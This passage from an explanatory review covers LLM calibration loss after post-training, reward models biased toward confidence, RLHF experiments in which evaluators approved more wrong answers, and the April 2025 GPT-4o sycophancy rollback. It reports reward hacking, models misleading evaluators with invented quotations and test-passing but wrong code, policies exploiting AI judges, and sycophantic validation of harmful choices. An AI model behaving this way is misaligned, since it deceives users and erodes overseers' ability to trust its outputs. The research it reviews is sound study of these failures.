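$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.20 in the first bin and are equal in the second. Each bin contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

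A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. In this example 130 of the 200 answers are right, so a model that gave 65% for every answer would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out this weakness. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

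GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after, which means its token probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were right. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice exams hardly changed (73.7% before and 74.0% after), and RLHF greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Differences between models can be much larger than this. On questions from US medical licensing exams, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

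### The same comparison on six open models

Repeating OpenAI's test requires both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of a model, which are easiest to get for open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the test on six open-weight models, again using MMLU and token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy before and after post-training | ECE before and after post-training |
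|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated, and most lost more calibration than GPT-4 did. The chat format contributed a little to this loss, since the post-trained models' average increase in ECE was 0.16 with it and 0.13 without it. In each family the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after post-training, but three pairs are weak evidence about much larger models.

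Post-training includes both imitation of demonstrations and training on preferences, and the GPT-4 experiment doesn't separate their effects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the pre-trained model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training (DPO). The DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better, so in this model family the miscalibration came mainly from preference training.

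### Confidence in words

Chatbot users normally see confidence expressed in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", rather than as token probabilities, and after RLHF the two can differ. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers rescaled the token probabilities. Some of the information that post-training had removed from the token probabilities could therefore still be recovered by asking the model how confident it was.

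But post-training also harms stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, in each of the four options in turn. The average ECE was 0.39 for the pre-trained models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. Both figures are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65.

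The post-trained models also gave the same answer a confidence rating 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic rating.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

The loss of calibration is reward hacking only if the reward favours confidence that the answer doesn't deserve. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using answers from RewardBench. They made two copies of an answer and added a confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its RewardBench pair. A policy could therefore raise its reward by claiming high confidence every time.

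In ordinary prose, the bias may be more against doubt than in favour of emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the reward model of OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. People relied on the plain statements 86% of the time, the emphatic ones 89% and the hedged ones about 10%. The easiest way for a model to gain reward is therefore to drop its hedges, and readers then trust the plain statement almost as much as an emphatic one. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that reliably won human approval during training, so the reward models may have learned this bias from people, who can also be misled into approving an error because it is stated confidently.

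When Leng and colleagues then trained policies, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence in 9 of 12 settings, although they write that it made calibration worse. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. Here that comes to about 93% before PPO and 94% after, so confidence rose less than accuracy did. With Mistral 7B, the changes were small, and ECE rose in some settings and fell in others.

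Leng and colleagues made another comparison that is more convincing because only the reward model differed. Both PPO runs included prompts that asked for a confidence score. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version trained further to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.22 after the first run and 0.12 after the second, and accuracy was about 77% in both. When the model answered without reasoning first, the retrained reward model gave a lower ECE on all six datasets. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence, at least when training prompts ask for a confidence score.

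Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a confidence of 0.9, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 points and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.05. However, the formula treats a high reward as a sign of a good answer, so an overrated answer would earn a bonus for high stated confidence.

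### Overconfidence from a sound reward

A model can lose calibration even if there is nothing wrong with the reward. Suppose a pre-trained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on a certain kind of question, and each answer is right that often. The model is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Reinforcement learning then gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so A scores 0.6 points on average and B scores 0.4.

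In the exact solution to the penalised objective, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If β is 0.05, that is a factor of about 55, and the probability of A rises from 60% to 98.8%. The share of sampled answers that are right rises from 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) to almost 60%. The model is more accurate, but its probability for A no longer matches A's 60% chance of being right. If the developers want only accuracy, this isn't reward hacking, because the proxy reward and the true reward are the same.

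The Mistral comparison fits this account. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. DPO's loss is not proper, so it does not encourage calibration in the same way.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) provides further support with a quick experiment on an RLHF policy that looked very miscalibrated. The researchers divided the logarithms of its probabilities by 2.5 and rescaled the results to add up to one, which turns 98% into about 83% in a choice between two options. The same divisor largely repaired calibration on several tests. This suggests that training had mostly exaggerated existing differences in the model's confidence rather than scrambled its sense of which answers were doubtful. The paper cautions that more intensive training might do damage that this method can't repair.

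A similar statistical correction worked on GPT-4o, a later model. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o's raw confidence was 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's was 100% on 45.7%. After the correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark.

The training algorithm can cause overconfidence too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, using a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. On synthetic data, PPO reached an ECE of 0.005, while GRPO, a popular alternative that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 0.239 with the same reward. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Removing that step lowered the ECE to 0.002.

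OpenAI's plots can't show which of these causes affected GPT-4. Concentration of probability seems more likely, because the plots use the probabilities of single letters, and a letter has no confident wording for a reward model to favour. For confidence stated in words, Leng and colleagues' experiment makes a biased reward model a more plausible cause.

### When guessing beats abstaining

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so always guessing gives the best average score.

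Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring the guessing model comes out ahead, although 30 of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, and stating the rule in the question. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

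$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

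"Why Language Models Hallucinate" doesn't attribute all false answers to post-training. A pre-trained model can be well calibrated and still make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training reduces some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions, but developers have little incentive to train a model to abstain if they choose between models by their test scores. This argument about incentives doesn't measure how many of a model's false answers the scoring causes.

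### Rewarding calibration directly

Developers who train on questions with known answers could include calibration in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and used this reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 points on average, while stating 90% scores 0.27 and stating 100% scores 0.20.

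With the Brier score as the penalty, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, even though it is perfectly calibrated. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

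Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and tested the models on six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
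| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose so much, and raised it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to almost one, as would happen if the model gave nearly every answer 100% confidence. Its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still nearly three times that of GPT-4 after post-training, although the two figures come from different questions and the 0.21 is for stated confidence.

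*CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The method had a lower ECE than every competing method on all four benchmarks at the smaller size and on three of the four at the larger. However, a reward like Damani and colleagues' needs a right answer to check against. Many requests to chatbots, such as for advice or an essay, don't have one, so a reward model or a person still has to score the responses.

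## Human evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF

Human scores are only useful if people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this harder. They paid people to judge answers from before and after training, then checked those judgements against the known solutions. The experiment bears on whether people overrate the same answers as the reward model does. OpenAI's summarisation experiment had given evidence that they don't.

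### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. In their study, the true reward, $R^*$, is correctness. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a proxy for it, and the human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of an evaluator with limited time. If $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ rise while $R^*$ stays flat, training has made the answers more convincing but no more accurate.

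The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 such arguments and then ran PPO with each of two reward models. They trained the task-specific reward model on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

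The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on a given input and checks its output, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The policy was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 solutions.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people evaluated code. Evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The training reward therefore gave a program one point if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning those that most of the starting model's programs passed. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests correlated at only 0.49.

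### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, could see the passage, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and during a training phase they dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

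Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know which model had produced the output.

On the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The scheme paid people to find the right verdict but also to overstate their confidence, so the approvals are more informative than the confidence ratings. Wen and colleagues warn against treating those ratings as true probabilities.

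### What changed after RLHF

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
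| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 65.1% of its wrong answers to reading questions (the false positive rate). Overall, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests.

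The reading results are unlikely to be due to chance. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 wrong answers, so its standard error is about five percentage points if the judgements are independent. Both reading increases are more than three times the standard error of the difference between two such rates. When Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate before and after RLHF, the p-value was 0.003 in both reading setups. For programming it was 0.049, which is weaker evidence and comes from only ten people.

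After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. On reading questions, the starting model often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. The RLHF model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with selected or invented quotations, and the gaps in its logic were harder to spot. Its wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

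Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a classifier that uses the model's internal activations. A similar classifier had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs was hardly better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### What approval is worth to a user

Suppose a user can't check the answers and relies on what evaluators have approved. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that evaluators approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

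$$\text{wrong share of approved answers} = \frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f + a\,t}$$

Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are right both before and after RLHF, and that evaluators approve 70% of the right ones each time. With the task-specific reward's false positive rates, they would approve 350 right and 205 wrong answers before RLHF, and 350 right and about 326 wrong answers after. The wrong share of approved answers would rise from 37% to 48%, although the model is no less accurate. With the general reward, the false positive rate after RLHF is 70.2%, so evaluators would approve right and wrong answers almost equally often, and their approval would reveal almost nothing about whether an answer is right.

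Assuming that half the answers are right is reasonable for the reading task, where accuracy stayed close to 50%. The 70% approval rate for right answers is invented and probably too high for the task-specific reward. If half the answers were right, the published error rates imply that evaluators approved about 55% of right answers before RLHF and 48% after, so the share of approved answers that were wrong would rise from 43% to 58%. These figures are rough because the error rates and the false positive rates come from partly different questions.

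The same increase in false positives would do less damage if the model were more accurate. If 90% of its answers were right, and evaluators still approved 70% of those, the share of approved answers that were wrong would rise from about 6% to 9%.

### How far the design supports the result

Evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They might have caught more of the errors with more time, but Wen and colleagues didn't test other time limits. However, Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgement.

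The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so neither model gets an easier set. On the reading task, both models also chose the same wrong option for each of these questions, so the increase must come from the arguments. The restriction leaves out questions that only the RLHF model got wrong, and nobody knows whether evaluators catch those errors more or less often.

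The comparison is less clean for programs, which can be wrong in many different ways. The training reward is a bigger problem. The researchers built it from the kind of simple test that evaluators were known to use, rather than learning a reward model from human preferences, so it shared the evaluators' weakness from the start. The result shows that a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that people and the training reward share, but it is poor evidence that ordinary reward models share people's weaknesses.

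Both policies had 7 billion parameters, which is small even for 2024. A stronger model would answer more questions correctly, so defending wrong answers would increase its reward less. But its remaining errors could be harder to spot, so these results don't show whether its false positive rate would be higher or lower.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the imperfect reward was responsible by also training the models with correctness itself as the reward and repeating the evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than it had with the imperfect reward. This is good evidence that the training rewards caused most of the change, but it doesn't show that those rewards were typical of RLHF.

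### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) make the strongest criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code for the reading task and found that neither reward model was given the passage. With only the question, the options and the argument, a reward model can't check the argument against the text. It can reward an answer for sounding plausible, but has little basis for judging whether the answer is right.

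The code cut the passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. It had learned very little about which answers were right, and arguing persuasively was one of the few ways left to raise its reward.

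They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer text. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. The proxy reward also rose, so the policy had learned to earn reward by answering correctly.

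In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again left out the text that had originally been missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the proxy reward rose, so reward hacking in the strict sense had disappeared even without the text. In their summary, they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the change of model or prompts mattered too. Hacking in the loose sense could still have remained.

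Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues told their critics the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators work under similar limits. People do often judge long answers without checking the sources, but the evaluators in this experiment had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper doesn't mention the missing text. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, which don't include the passage, but the main text describes the method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't discuss the omission.

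The control policy trained on correctness did become more accurate on the reading task, perhaps by learning from the few questions it could answer or from clues in the wording of the options. If its passages were shortened in the same way, the information the reward model lacked seems to have done more harm than the information the policy lacked.

The programming task has milder faults. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that evaluators struggled with. They didn't retrain the programming model, and they tested only the general reward on the reading task. They also didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say how often people would have approved the corrected model's wrong answers. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive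 to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

The original measurements therefore still show that people approved more of these models' wrong answers after training. However, the experiment no longer supports the claim that this happens under normal RLHF, or that a well-built reward model would produce a 24-point increase.

### Approval and outcomes in later experiments

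Two experiments from 2025 also found that higher approval doesn't always mean more truthful answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of answers with the highest evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The marketplace result counts kinds of language, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

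In *RLHS* (2025), participants interacted with an AI assistant in a marketplace, rated it, and then learned how their purchase had turned out. Their satisfaction with the RLHF-trained assistant then fell sharply ($p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$). The paper proposes collecting feedback after people have seen a simulated outcome. An assistant trained this way had a slightly lower initial rating, but its ratings held up better once participants learned the outcome. The evaluators had lacked information when they first rated the assistant, much as the reward models did in the reading task.

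A stronger model can also learn to exploit a judge that does have the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each solution without a reference answer, which the researchers used only to measure the results. During training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined.

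Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when the two are unrelated. In the worked example with 1,000 answers, the rise in false positives would lower this coefficient from 0.29 to 0.05. In their ordinary runs, the coefficient fell steadily because the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

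Adding a critic largely prevented this. The same model also learned to write short objections to each solution and earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's reliability then stayed stable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the reference answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers limited objections to 150 words.

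This experiment avoids the main faults of the reading task, because the judge saw the whole problem and the policy could learn to solve it. But the judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show how often people would accept the same solutions.

AI judges can also be misled even when no model has been trained against them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers, with and without an explanation. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones. Two of the newest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included.

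### Whether help makes people better evaluators

An AI assistant might help people who miss errors because they lack time or knowledge, but it can get the same questions wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

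*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. Most forms of help made people rely too much on the assistant when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the assistant got right and did not lower it on cases the assistant got wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning, which may explain why showing the verdict does harm.

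*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested different explanations of answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model much stronger than those in the 2024 experiment. School-leavers judged answers to difficult science and maths problems that they mostly couldn't solve. The study used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so readers can calculate the false positive rates from the published figures.

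| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Showing people arguments on both sides gave the lowest false positive rate and the lowest share of wrong answers among those approved. One-sided arguments led people to approve more right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues say that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of approved answers that were wrong, but by that definition it was highest when people saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so most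 of the differences in the false positive rate could be due to chance. The study compares explanations of one finished model's answers, so it can't show whether RLHF had made those answers more convincing.

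## Two reward faults that reached ChatGPT users

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, paid evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model went through RLHF. A related problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, because users who had tried it seemed to like it. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear rather than what was accurate. A year later, OpenAI described another fault, a habit of mentioning goblins. It traced both faults to rewards it had used in training.

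### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o usually combined many small changes that the company had tested separately. OpenAI trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that combined several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The resulting behaviour depended on the signals and their weights.

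The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made other changes, including to how training used customers' feedback. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

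Some invented numbers show how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings puts the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the candid answer leads by

$$(1-w)\cdot 1 - w\cdot 1.5 = 1 - 2.5w$$

The lead is 0.25 points when $w$ is 0.3 and −0.25 points when $w$ is 0.5. If a model starts out giving both answers equally often and β is 0.05, then under the exact solution to the penalised objective it would flatter 0.7% of the time when $w$ is 0.3 and 99.3% of the time when $w$ is 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, and real training may stop well short of the exact solution. But a moderate change in the weights can reverse a model's behaviour even if none of the individual rewards has become worse.

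The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon shared examples, including one in which the model congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

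### What the checks found before release

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts about maths, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk.

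The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' vague unease. It chose the numbers, mainly because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test for the same reason it did well in training. The fourth premise of the argument against RLHF describes this situation, in which the people who evaluate a model share the blind spots of its reward. The expert testers judged the model differently, and only their complaint pointed to the fault.

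OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, but did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### Agreement in preference data

Paid labellers can reward flattery too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these descriptions which answer people had chosen. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

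Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six points. But training with a small β can turn a preference of that size into a common behaviour, as in the earlier calculation about a rare flaw.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answers may have scored higher partly because they were more detailed, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but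 on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat mistakes, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

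Crowd workers shown the same kinds of answer tended to prefer the truthful one, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They were judging answers to someone else's question, so they had no personal stake in the misconceptions. With thumbs ratings, the person who holds the mistaken belief also judges the answer, so a correction may be even less welcome. Users also rate advice before they have found out whether it was any good.

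More recent work suggests that paid labellers prefer agreement less strongly than the usual explanation of sycophancy implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets and separated cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

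| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, people favoured agreement more when the user was right. The Arena, whose voters judge answers to their own prompts, resembles the thumbs data more than the other two datasets do. There, the gap was largest where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of correct claims could still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, but they didn't test this by training models on these datasets.

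### Sycophancy before preference training

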